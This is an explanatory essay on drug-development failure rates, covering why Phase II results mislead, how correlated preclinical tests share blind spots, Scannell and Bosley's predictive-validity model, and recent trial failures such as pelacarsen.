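The best-known validation study comes from Emulate, a company that sells organ chips. Ewart and colleagues (2022) used 870 liver chips to test 27 drugs whose effects on the human liver were already known. They reported a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100%. These figures are much better than those for animals, but the comparison isn't fair because the drugs were a chosen set and the chips had to detect damage to only one organ. Few of the drugs were harmless, so the chips could have a fairly high rate of false alarms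 and still reach 100% specificity in this study.

Bailey and Balls argue that non-animal tests could have prevented the TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 disasters. But researchers showed this afterwards, when they already knew what kind of harm to look for. A company with a new molecule has to decide which organs and immune cells to test without that knowledge.

US policy has moved ahead of this evidence. A law passed in December 2022 ended the explicit federal requirement for animal tests before human trials. In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal testing in safety studies, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs that includes many cancer treatments. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that would let developers of many such antibodies shorten or skip six-month toxicity studies in monkeys.

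Antibodies are a sensible place to start replacing animal tests, because many of them bind so specifically to human proteins that they do little in other species. Saving money on animals is a weaker reason. The FDA roadmap says that a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys, at up to $50,000 each, and that development costs $650 million to $750 million. The monkeys therefore cost at most $7.2 million, about 1% of the total. Larger savings would have to come from dropping flawed candidates sooner, as the roadmap also argues, and that requires new tests that predict human results better than animal tests do.

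Organ chips may well detect safety problems, at least one organ at a time. Detecting that a drug acts on the wrong target is harder. A liver chip can show that a heart tablet doesn't poison liver cells, but it can't show whether the tablet prevents heart attacks, because it has no arteries that have been narrowing for 40 years.

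## What human trials fail to detect

Testing a drug in people avoids many of the problems of testing it in cells and mice, but many flawed candidates still pass early human trials. At BIO's rates, 42% of the programmes that reach Phase III fail there, although most had Phase II results that looked good enough to justify a much larger trial.

The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and medical devices that did well in Phase II and badly in Phase III. The larger Phase III trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. FDA staff picked the cases from a larger pool to cover many kinds of disease, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The agency also had a position to defend, since it was responding to growing interest in approving products without Phase III trials. Still,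 the collection is a good guide to how Phase II results can be misleading.

### Small trials and lucky results

Suppose a new antidepressant lowers patients' scores on a depression scale by 2 points more than a placebo does. Scores vary a lot between patients, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A company gives the drug to 50 people and a placebo to another 50. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is

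10 × √(2/50) = 2 points

The company will go on to Phase III only if the result is statistically significant, which here requires a measured benefit of at least 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points. The true benefit is 2 points, so the trial can succeed only by overestimating it. The chance of that is 17%. The average result among the trials that succeed is

d + SE × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) = 2 + 2 × 0.252 / 0.169 = 5.0 points

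Here d is the true benefit, SE is the standard error, and z is the number of standard errors between the true benefit and the threshold (0.96). φ and Φ are the height of the normal curve at z and the area to the left of it. The typical successful trial therefore overstates the benefit two and a half times. The same formula gives these results for other drugs and trial sizes:

| True benefit (points) | Patients per group | Chance of passing | Average measured benefit if it passes |
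|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.5% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 50 | 17% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 71% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 52% | 2.8 |

Among drugs that pass the small trial, useless ones look almost as effective as weak ones. Quadrupling the number of patients removes most of the exaggeration in the measured effects.

The company now plans its Phase III trial around a benefit of 5 points. With about 85 patients per group, the trial would have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit that large, but only about a 25% chance of detecting the real benefit of 2 points. It would need about 525 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the real benefit. The drug will probably fail, and it will seem to have stopped working between the two trials.

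An unusually good trial result is usually due partly to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next trial. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean. Companies make the problem worse when they test several candidates and advance the one with the best result, because the best result is also likely to be one of the luckiest.

Lithium, an old treatment for bipolar disorder, is probably an example. Researchers tried it against amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement. They gave 44 patients the standard drug, riluzole, with or without lithium. After 15 months, 30% of the patients on riluzole alone had died, and none of those on lithium had. The lithium group's muscles and lungs had also declined more slowly. In the Phase III trial, more than 200 patients took riluzole with either lithium or a placebo for 18 months. This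 time 50% of the lithium group survived, compared with 59% of the placebo group, and health declined equally fast in both. The size of the first trial's effect should have made people suspicious, since riluzole itself extends survival by only two or three months.

A somewhat larger Phase II trial can still give a false positive, even if it measures survival directly. Sanofi's breast cancer drug iniparib significantly lengthened survival in a trial of 123 patients. In a later trial of 519, median survival was 11.8 months with the drug and 11.1 without it, not a significant difference. A clotting protein called factor VIIa reduced deaths from bleeding in the brain in a trial of 399 patients. In the next trial, of nearly 850, about 20% died with or without it.

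Companies sometimes advance a drug without a statistically significant Phase II result. GlaxoSmithKline's lung cancer vaccine MAGE-A3 produced only a non-significant improvement, and the company still went ahead with a trial of 2,272 patients. A Phase II "pass" is a company's decision to continue, so the miss rate of Phase II depends partly on how optimistic companies are.

### Short trials, missing controls and chosen subgroups

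Many Phase II trials are also too short. Roche's schizophrenia drug bitopertin reduced symptoms such as social withdrawal by 25% compared with a placebo in an eight-week study. In two Phase III trials, which followed patients for a year or more, it did no better than a placebo. These trials can't show whether the benefit faded or the early result was due to chance.

Other early trials have no control group. Doctors put the Exhale stent, a small tube that lets trapped air out of the lungs, into 35 patients with severe emphysema. Six months later the patients had better lung function and fewer symptoms than before. But people often join a trial when they feel especially ill, and many would have improved somewhat without treatment. The Phase III trial compared the stent with a sham procedure in more than 300 patients and found no difference at six months.

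Researchers can also find success in a subgroup. In a Phase II trial of NicVAX, a vaccine meant to keep nicotine out of the brain, the smokers who developed the most antibodies were more likely to quit than those who received a placebo. This comparison is unfair because people with the strongest immune response may be younger or healthier, and researchers can't identify the people in the placebo group who would have responded as strongly. Both Phase III trials failed, and in one of them about 11% of smokers quit in both the vaccine and placebo groups.

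Even without this bias, looking at many subgroups produces false successes. If a drug does nothing and researchers examine ten separate subgroups, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

Sometimes the Phase II data are wrong. After Pfizer's lung cancer drug figitumumab failed, the company found that nobody had confirmed the tumour shrinkage in some of the patients counted as responding in Phase II, and it retracted the article reporting the Phase II results.

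### A side effect of one injection in 1,400

A long-acting form of olanzapine is the only case in the FDA collection in which Phase III confirmed that the drug worked but found it less safe than expected. Doctors had long prescribed olanzapine tablets for schizophrenia, but many patients forget or refuse daily tablets, so Eli Lilly developed an injection. Early studies suggested that the injection worked about as well as the tablets and showed no new safety problem.

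Early in Phase III, two patients became profoundly sedated within an hour of an injection. Eli Lilly's researchers then reviewed all side effects in the injection's trials and found other cases of sedation, confusion and loss of consciousness, some as late as three hours after patients were injected. The drug had probably entered a blood vessel by accident, which would release it all at once.

The reaction followed 0.07% of injections, or about one in 1,400. An early trial could easily miss something so rare. If 100 patients each had four injections, there would be a 76% chance of seeing no cases. But patients stay on the drug for years, so the small risk per injection adds up, and the reaction affected about 1.2% of patients.

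The FDA approved the injection anyway, on condition that health workers watch every patient for three hours afterwards. So a serious harm found in Phase III doesn't necessarily make a candidate flawed, because the benefit may still outweigh the harm if doctors can manage it.

### Better blood tests without better health

In at least six of the FDA's 22 cases, a drug or vaccine improved a biological marker in Phase II but failed to help patients in Phase III. Some markers do work well as surrogate endpoints. Lower blood pressure reliably means fewer strokes, and less HIV in the blood means a lower risk of AIDS.

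The marker may have little influence on the disease. GlaxoSmithKline's heart drug darapladib greatly reduced blood levels of an inflammatory protein that seemed to predict heart attacks. Two later trials, with more than 28,000 patients in total, found no benefit. In one, 9.7% of patients on the drug had a heart attack or another event the researchers were counting, compared with 10.4% on a placebo. In the other, the figures were 16.3% and 15.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

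A drug can also do harm that the marker doesn't capture. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as intended. But in a Phase III trial of more than 15,000 people, those taking it were 25% more likely than the placebo group to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die. Their blood pressure also rose significantly. Researchers had sometimes seen small increases in Phase II, but the cholesterol results were so encouraging that Pfizer continued.

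### Pelacarsen

Pelacarsen, a monthly injection from Novartis, closely resembles the hypothetical heart tablet in the first section. It lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. About one person in five has a high level, mostly for genetic reasons, and these people have more heart disease.

Pelacarsen's Phase II trial had 286 patients (HCPLive, 2026). Ionis (2022), which licensed the drug to Novartis, reported that the dose later used in Phase III brought Lp(a) below the recommended risk threshold in 98% of participants. This was an excellent result for a Phase II trial, but the trial was too small to compare heart attack rates.

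The Phase III trial, HORIZON, enrolled about 8,300 people with high Lp(a) and cardiovascular disease. Researchers counted cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, and urgent operations to reopen blocked arteries. On 4 September 2026, Novartis (2026) announced that pelacarsen had lowered Lp(a) but not reduced the number of these events.

The full results came in November. HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) gives the main figures, after a median follow-up of 4.7 years:

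| | Pelacarsen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,157 | 4,165 |
| Median Lp(a) before treatment, both groups together | 236 nmol/L | 236 nmol/L |
| Lp(a) after 12 months | 64.4 nmol/L | 233.4 nmol/L |
| Patients with a major cardiovascular event | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Same, among patients with the highest Lp(a) at the start | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 37.3% | 41.1% |

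A lucky Phase II result can't explain this failure, because the effect on Lp(a) held up in a trial nearly 30 times as large. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports an average reduction of 78%. The drug lowered Lp(a) as intended, but patients were no better off.

HORIZON was also large enough to rule out a big benefit. A rough calculation from the number of events gives a 95% confidence interval from a 9% reduction in risk to a 14% increase. A smaller benefit is still possible, particularly because many patients stopped treatment. BioSpace's *Details from Novartis' failed cardiovascular trial offer 'little silver lining' for rivals* (2026) reports that 35.1% of the pelacarsen group stopped early, compared with 18.3% of the placebo group. If pelacarsen cut risk by 15% in people who took it, and 35% of patients had stopped on the first day, the reduction across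 the whole group would have been about 10%. Most of them presumably stopped later, so the reduction would have been larger.

Among patients who took their injections without interruption, 11% of the pelacarsen group and 10.1% of the placebo group had an event. This result is discouraging, but the comparison is no longer properly random because people who keep up with treatment differ from those who stop. BioSpace describes a subgroup analysis that favours the drug, with events in 9.1% of patients on pelacarsen and 10.4% on placebo. The group Novartis chose in advance, patients with the highest Lp(a), is a better guide, and it showed no difference.

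It is less clear whether Lp(a) is a bad target. Novartis still calls it a cause of cardiovascular disease, and that could be true even though pelacarsen failed. People with high Lp(a) have had it from birth, so lowering it for five years after their arteries are diseased may be too late. The patients were also taking other heart drugs, which may have left little for pelacarsen to improve. Citi analyst Geoffrey Meacham, quoted in Bloomberg's *Novartis Drug Fails Key Test for New Heart Disease Approach*, said he "would not declare the mechanism dead." Amgen is testing a drug called olpasiran that lowers Lp(a) more than pelacarsen does. After seeing the full results, the investment bank Leerink Partners cut its estimate of olpasiran's chance of success from 50% to 20%, which seems a sensible reaction to one large negative trial of a similar approach.

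Whatever the explanation, pelacarsen is a flawed candidate for the patients in HORIZON, and Phase II could not have revealed the flaw.

### Del-desiran

Four days after the pelacarsen announcement, Novartis reported that del-desiran had also failed in Phase III. The drug is meant to treat myotonic dystrophy type 1, an inherited disease that weakens and stiffens muscles, by destroying the genetic messages that cells use to make a harmful protein.

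This trial measured how quickly patients could open a clenched fist, which is something they would notice. Patients held the fist for several seconds before opening it, and a camera recorded them, according to Graham and Satija's *Novartis shares sink on second pipeline setback this week*. Del-desiran didn't shorten the time significantly compared with a placebo. The trial lasted 54 weeks, according to cash.ch's *Novartis verfehlt mit Medikament Hauptziel in Studie zu Muskelkrankheit*.

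Novartis had acquired del-desiran by buying the biotechnology company Avidity for $12 billion, in a deal that closed only seven months earlier. Buyers on that scale can examine a great deal of unpublished data, and Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year. (An AI start-up that simulates trials had forecast this failure but wrongly expected pelacarsen to succeed, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.)

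The dystrophy drug's failure is weaker evidence of a flaw than pelacarsen's because its trial was small. BioSpace's *Novartis' $12B Avidity acquisition hits Phase 3 speedbump as dystrophy drug disappoints* (2026) reports that nearly 160 patients enrolled. If Novartis split them evenly between drug and placebo, a real benefit of 0.3 standard deviations would have produced a significant result slightly less than half the time. Companies developing drugs for rare diseases often can't find enough patients for a larger trial.

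Novartis also said it saw "evidence of clinical activity" in its secondary and exploratory measures, but it didn't publish the numbers. These measures carry the same risk as subgroups, since a company that looks at enough of them will probably find one that improved by chance. Until the full data are out, outsiders can't tell whether del-desiran is useless or modestly helpful.

### Flaws in approved drugs

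Phase III trials miss flaws too, including harms too rare to show up among a few thousand patients.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA or the manufacturer took at least one serious safety action after approval. They took 123 actions in all: 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

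The 32% figure greatly overestimates the share of approved drugs that are flawed, because a drug with a boxed warning can still do more good than harm, as injectable olanzapine shows. The three withdrawals, 1.4% of the total, underestimate it because they leave out drugs that are safe but don't work, a failure that doctors and patients may never notice.

Drugs that don't work are a particular risk with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition if it improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit. The company is then supposed to confirm the benefit in a further trial. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had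 shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43%), but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were still waiting for a decision.

The remaining 57% may still work. Some confirmatory trials were unfinished, and others showed that the drug delayed tumour growth, which may matter to patients even if they live no longer. But at least nine uses received regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better, so approval is a weak guarantee of those benefits for these drugs.

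Regulators also disagree about how much testing is enough. European authorities approved the CoStar heart stent after a small trial, and European doctors used it widely. The FDA insisted on a larger trial of 1,700 patients, in which 11% of those with a CoStar stent had a major cardiac event within eight months, compared with 6.9% of those with a rival stent. Anyone who treated European approval as proof that a device was sound would have counted CoStar as a success.

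### When approval doesn't prove that a drug is sound

The miss rates calculated earlier treated all 79 drugs approved from an initial 1,000 programmes as sound. Any flawed drugs among the 79 passed every stage, so leaving them out makes every stage look better than it is. The table repeats the calculation with different flawed shares among approved drugs, still assuming that trials never stop a sound candidate:

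| Flawed share of approved drugs | Miss rate, Phase I | Miss rate, Phase II | Miss rate, Phase III | Miss rate, regulatory review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 16% | 11% | 0% |
| 1.4% | 48% | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| 5% | 48% | 17% | 16% | 33% |
| 10% | 48% | 18% | 20% | 49% |
| 20% | 49% | 19% | 27% | 66% |

If 10% of approved drugs are flawed, about eight more flawed candidates pass each phase. This hardly changes the figures for the early stages, which already pass many flawed candidates (441 in Phase I), but it doubles the number that pass Phase III, from eight to about 16.

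The 1.4% row counts only safety withdrawals, so it is close to a minimum. Including ineffective drugs could easily raise the share. If one approval in ten were accelerated and half of those drugs didn't work, they alone would account for 5% of approved drugs. A flawed share of 5% to 10% seems plausible, though no study has measured it. If 10% of approved drugs were flawed, human trials and regulatory review would still be stopping more than 99% of the flawed candidates that enter Phase I.

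## Why several tests in a row protect less than their number suggests

A candidate that reaches Phase III has usually passed binding assays, cell tests, animal studies and two rounds of human trials. Multiplying the tests' miss rates gives the correct combined rate only if the tests err independently, so that a flawed candidate that passes one test is no more likely than any other flawed candidate to pass the next. If each test independently passes one flawed candidate in five, two tests together pass one in 25, and three pass one in 125.

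Suppose 100 flawed candidates go through two tests that each pass 20 of them, and 15 of the 100 have a flaw that neither test can detect. Perhaps those 15 act on the wrong target, and both tests use mice with the same artificial disease. Each test then passes the 15 plus five of the other 85. If the tests err independently on the 85, the share of flawed candidates that pass both is

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.05 / 0.85)² = 15.3%

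Adding more tests with the same blind spot barely helps:

| Tests in a row | Flawed candidates that pass all of them, if errors are independent | Same, if 15% are invisible to every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 15.0% |

The second test stops 80% of flawed candidates when applied to all of them, but fewer than five of the 20 that passed the first test.

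For any two tests with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of flawed candidates that pass both is

m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where r is the correlation between the two tests' mistakes. With two miss rates of 20%, this comes to 4% plus 16% times r. In the example r is about 0.7, but even a correlation of 0.25 doubles the combined miss rate from 4% to 8%.

We can safely multiply the miss rates calculated earlier for Phases I, II and III, because each one describes the candidates that reached that phase. Hingorani and colleagues come closer to multiplying rates measured in isolation. They combine preclinical and clinical error rates in a single formula, and use the standard 5% false positive rate for trials regardless of what testing the candidates went through before. Their assumption that earlier tests don't change this rate is fairly safe, because a well-run trial passes a useless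 drug mostly by chance, and that chance doesn't depend on how the drug did in mice.

Mistakes caused by a mismatch between the test and the patient carry over from one test to the next. If a drug protects young rats from a stroke but can't help elderly people, a second laboratory using more young rats will confirm the misleading result. Scannell and Bosley distinguish reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result twice, from validity, which is whether the result is right. Larger samples improve reliability but not validity.

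Two tests can also miss fewer flawed candidates than multiplying their miss rates suggests, if they detect different flaws. Suppose 50 of 100 flawed candidates are toxic and the other 50 are harmless but useless. A perfect toxicity test passes the useless ones and a perfect efficacy test passes the toxic ones, so each has a miss rate of 50%. Multiplying these rates suggests that 25% of the flawed candidates will pass both tests, but none do. This is why measurements of toxicity, efficacy and how the body handles a drug are much more informative together. But Scannell and Bosley point out that few candidates score well on several unrelated measurements, so chemists have to screen many more to find one that does.

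### Scores, thresholds and predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley build these ideas into a mathematical model. Every candidate has a score on each measurement, such as how tightly it binds or how well it works in mice, and a final score for how it would do after full testing. The scores follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, and each pair of measurements has its own correlation. At each stage, the company passes the candidates that score above a threshold. A candidate is sound if its final score is above a separate threshold.

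The model treats predictive validity as the correlation between a test's scores and the final scores. At 1 the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 its ranking is worthless. For a single test with score Y and threshold y, and a final score R with threshold r, the share of passing candidates that are sound is

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

The threshold also represents throughput, the number of candidates a company can screen. A company that accepts only the best one in 1,000 has to test about 1,000 candidates for each one it keeps.

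The table applies this formula to a collection of molecules of which 1% are sound. (Scannell and Bosley present their own results as contour plots.)

| Predictive validity | Sound share if the best 1 in 1,000 pass | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

Scannell and Bosley's main result is that a change of 0.1 in predictive validity can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in throughput. In the table, starting from one in 1,000, raising validity from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many molecules. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 helps more than screening 100 times as many. At higher validities, an increase of 0.1 no longer offsets a 100-fold change, because extra screening then helps more.

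Screening more molecules with a weak test helps so little because the top scores come mostly from a quality that is irrelevant to patients. A larger screen finds molecules with even more of that quality.

The exact numbers depend on the assumption of a bell curve. Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. They also suggest that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 in a correlation small, if they could measure it at all, while everyone would notice a tenfold rise in throughput. If Scannell and Bosley are right, companies have a strong incentive to increase throughput, even though the correlation matters more.

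In the model, a series of mediocre tests can also perform much worse than one good test. In one set of examples, a tenth of the candidates are sound, and a tenth of all candidates would meet each test's threshold. With a single test that has a validity of 0.9, the company has to screen 14 candidates for each sound one it finds. It has to screen 33 with two tests at 0.7 and 70 with three at 0.6, and in both cases a larger share of the candidates that pass are flawed than with the single test. With four tests at 0.3, it screens about 739 candidates per sound one, and 52% of those that pass all four are flawed.

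### Tests that agree with each other but not with patients

Companies usually judge an assay by whether its results hold up in the next test, since they won't have patient data for years. This would be reasonable if agreement carried over from one step to the next, but it often doesn't. If an assay has a correlation of a with an animal study, and the animal study has a correlation of c with patients' results, the assay's own correlation with patients can lie anywhere in the range

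ac ± √((1 − a²)(1 − c²))

Suppose the correlation between an assay and an animal study (a) is 0.8, which most laboratories would be very happy with, and the correlation between the animal study and patient outcomes (c) is 0.5. The assay's own correlation with patient outcomes, its predictive validity, could then be anything from −0.12 to 0.92. The assay and the animal study may agree because both detect something that matters to patients, or because both respond to the same irrelevant property.

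Adding a second test can make decisions worse if it is much less valid than the first and strongly correlated with it. Suppose a tenth of candidates are sound, and a first test with a validity of 0.5 passes the top tenth. About 32% of those that pass are sound. If a second test has the same threshold but a validity of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first, only about 26% of the candidates that pass both are sound.

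The two tests agree mostly because both scores depend on the same irrelevant property, so requiring a high score on both selects for that property. The clumping molecules described earlier are a simple example, because they can pass both a binding assay and a cell test. The second test would still look excellent to the company, because more than half of the candidates that passed the first test would pass it too, compared with a tenth of all candidates.

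### Why drugs cost more to develop despite better tools

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. The cost per drug therefore rose nearly 100-fold. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips improve rapidly. Over part of the same period, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster.

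Scannell and Bosley think falling predictive validity cancelled out these gains. A good laboratory model of a disease soon leads to good drugs, and researchers then have less reason to keep using it. They move on to untreated diseases, many of which lack treatments because the models for them are bad. The average validity of the models in use therefore falls, even if no model gets worse. Scannell and Bosley also suspect companies were too enthusiastic about fast tests on isolated proteins, because managers can count the molecules tested but can only guess at a test's validity.

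Scannell and Bosley's explanation is a hypothesis, and it is hard to check because nobody measured the average validity of disease models in 1960. Their calculations show that a modest fall in validity would be enough to explain the trend, but not that validity fell. They criticise the popular claim that the easy drugs have already been found, partly because its supporters tend to judge how easy a discovery was by how much it cost. Their own explanation could be circular in the same way unless someone measures validity separately from success.

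Changes in clinical success rates also can't explain most of the rise in cost. In the long series described earlier, the average likelihood of approval was about 10% in the 1960s and about 9% in the 2000s and 2010s, so most of the 100-fold increase in cost must come from spending more per candidate, in the laboratory or in trials. Scannell and Bosley could fairly reply that so much extra screening should have raised success rates, and that falling validity would explain why it didn't. Falling validity is therefore a plausible reason why better tools didn't help, but a less convincing explanation for the whole increase in cost.

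Competition from older drugs is a simpler explanation for part of it. A new drug has to improve on existing treatments, which can require longer or larger trials. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which the average time in clinical trials rose from 83.1 months for drugs approved in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months for those approved in the following five years. In Scannell and Bosley's model, competition raises the final threshold, so fewer molecules are good enough. If a test has a validity of 0.5 and passes the top-scoring one in 1,000 molecules, 23% of those it passes are good enough when 1% of all molecules are, but only 5% when 0.1% are.

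Jackson and colleagues add that mergers can close promising projects. They doubt that stricter regulation is a major cause, although two of the five work for the FDA. Scannell and Bosley's view gets some support from a rise in drug approvals that began around 2012, which they attribute to better models for certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

Scannell still holds this view. *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) describes the collapse of predictive validity as the core of the cost problem. Its second part, also in Drug Target Review, gives the companies Vertex and Regeneron as examples of good "problem choice" because they concentrate on diseases with exceptionally strong human genetic evidence. That may be a sensible strategy for a company, but it doesn't help patients whose diseases have no good model.

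### Measuring predictive validity

In *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), Scannell, Bosley and colleagues examine how companies might evaluate and improve predictive validity. They argue that companies neglect it largely because it is hard to measure before projects succeed or fail.

Measuring a test's validity precisely takes many drugs. If researchers ran a test on 30 drugs with known effects in people and found a correlation of 0.5 between the results and those effects, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.17 to 0.73. To estimate the correlation to within about 0.1, they would need over 200 drugs. Scannell and Bosley put the number of approved drug molecules for all diseases at around 1,000, so the differences in validity that matter most in their model are usually too small to detect in a single disease.

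*Assessing Scientific Soundness and Translational Value of Animal Studies on DPP4 Inhibitors* compares more directly how animals and people responded to the same diabetes drugs on the same measurements. Collecting the data was relatively easy, but getting access to it was a bottleneck. Many of the animal studies were probably too small, and the comparison covers only one class of drugs.

Some diseases have too few drugs to try this. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* points out that a few weakly effective drugs can hardly establish a model's predictive validity. It adds that a model chosen because it detects existing drugs may miss one that works in a new way.

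For such diseases, Scannell and Bosley suggest that scientists rely more on their own judgement of which models are valid, even if that means screening a tenth as many molecules. They also want journals to make authors state the limits within which a model should hold, as physicists do for their theories. These suggestions are reasonable, but experts can also overlook flaws, particularly if they learned their field using the same models.

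### Cancer drugs and vaccines

If tests predict patients' results better in some diseases than in others, success rates should also differ between diseases, and they appear to. Wong and colleagues report that 3.4% of cancer programmes entering Phase I win approval, compared with 33.4% of programmes for vaccines against infectious diseases.

But much of this tenfold gap comes from the way they count. Their overall rate subtracts programmes that are still running, which makes success rates look too low. This probably hurts cancer drugs most, because their median time in trials is 13.1 years, compared with 5.9 to 7.2 years for other disease groups. Companies also test many cancer drugs against several tumours. The table compares the two groups using different methods:

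| Method | Cancer | Vaccines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, published overall rate | 3.4% | 33.4% | 9.8 |
| All diseases, stage rates multiplied | 6.7% | 38.2% | 5.7 |
| All diseases, recorded trials only (2005–2015) | 2.1% | 11.4% | 5.4 |
| Main disease for each drug, published overall rate | 11.4% | 31.6% | 2.8 |
| Main disease for each drug, stage rates multiplied | 20.6% | 36.8% | 1.8 |

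The gap is therefore between about twofold and sixfold, depending on whether a drug's failure in its fourth cancer should count.

For each drug's main disease, cancer drugs and vaccines do about equally well in Phase I (79% and 76%) and Phase II (54% and 57%). Almost the whole gap between them comes from Phase III and regulatory review, which 85% of vaccines pass but only 49% of cancer drugs do. This fits the model well if Phase II results predict Phase III results better for vaccines. They might, because researchers can measure within weeks whether a vaccine produces antibodies, and for many infections antibodies are closely related to protection. A shrinking tumour is a less certain sign that a patient will live longer.

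The difference could also come from the base rate. Some vaccine programmes update vaccines that already work, and a high proportion of these updates would succeed however companies tested them.

### Choosing patients with a biomarker

A biomarker is a measurable sign such as a mutation or a protein level. Some trials use one to enrol only the patients in whom the drug should work. For 2005–2015, Wong and colleagues found a likelihood of approval of 10.3% for programmes that selected patients this way and 5.5% for the rest:

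| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III to approval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, with biomarker | 44.5% | 38.6% | 60.2% | 10.3% |
| All diseases, without | 34.7% | 26.8% | 59.0% | 5.5% |
| Cancer, with biomarker | 43.5% | 38.8% | 63.6% | 10.7% |
| Cancer, without | 28.0% | 17.4% | 33.6% | 1.6% |

Within cancer, programmes with a biomarker did nearly twice as well in Phase III as those without, and more than six times as well overall. The top two rows show almost no difference in Phase III, but they largely compare cancer drugs with drugs for easier diseases, since cancer accounts for 63% of the Phase III programmes with a biomarker and only 16% of those without. Outside cancer, too few programmes had a biomarker to conclude much.

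A possible explanation, based on Scannell and Bosley's model, is that a laboratory test predicts a trial's result better when the trial closely resembles the test. Laboratory tests of a cancer drug often use cells with a particular mutation, so the trial resembles them more closely if every patient has that mutation.

The sixfold difference almost certainly exaggerates the effect of choosing patients. Companies can use a biomarker only if they know something about how the disease works, and that knowledge also helps them choose a good target. Only 7.1% of the programmes that used biomarkers used them in every phase, so the overall rates combine results from different groups of drugs. Some companies may have added a biomarker after seeing which patients did well in Phase II. The Phase III result for cancer is based on only 77 programmes. When Wong and colleagues used a broader definition that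 included trials evaluating new biomarkers, they found no significant difference in overall success.

### Evidence with different blind spots

Human genetic evidence should be a useful addition to laboratory tests because it comes from people who developed the disease naturally. It has errors of its own, but there is no reason to expect the same errors in mouse studies.

Minikel and colleagues found that programmes with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval as those without it. Some of this gap could reflect differences between diseases. Fields with more genetic evidence also had higher success rates in general (a correlation of 0.59), so pooling the fields partly compares easier ones with harder ones. These differences can't be the main explanation, because the ratio was above 1 in nearly all of the 17 fields and above 2 in 11 of them.

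Minikel and colleagues considered whether companies with genetic evidence might also have had better molecules. They compared different uses of the same drugs, allowing for how far each drug got in any disease, and found that the odds of reaching a later stage were 82% higher for uses with genetic support. The advantage also grew with the researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene, which is hard to explain if genetic support is just a sign of a well-run company.

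Of the four comparisons in this section, this is the best evidence that a test helps when it misses different flaws from the others, but it is retrospective. King and colleagues cite a prediction that raising the share of new drugs with genetic support from 15% to 50% would cut the direct research cost per launched drug by 22%, give or take 13 percentage points. That saving is modest next to a 100-fold rise in costs.

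### AstraZeneca's new selection criteria

AstraZeneca changed how it chose drug candidates after a run of failures. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and set out five criteria: the right target, tissue, patient, safety and commercial potential. The first four concern different scientific questions, so a candidate that meets one by luck is little more likely to meet the others.

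AstraZeneca later reported that its success rate from choosing a candidate to completing Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The improvement is encouraging, but the company had no control group, and its own employees and shareholders wrote the report.

AstraZeneca's success rate would probably have improved somewhat anyway. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), the company's late-stage candidates had been failing more often than the industry average, and companies tend to recover somewhat after an unusually bad period whatever they do. BioCentury also objects that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. If the company moved towards safer targets, a larger share of its candidates were sound before testing, and the same tests would have produced more successes.

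The median trial lengths given earlier add up to more than eight years for the three phases, so few candidates chosen in 2012 could have finished Phase III by 2016. The 19% must come largely from later-stage candidates that AstraZeneca had chosen before or during the reform. It may show that the company got better at dropping weak candidates, which is valuable but different from choosing better ones at the start.

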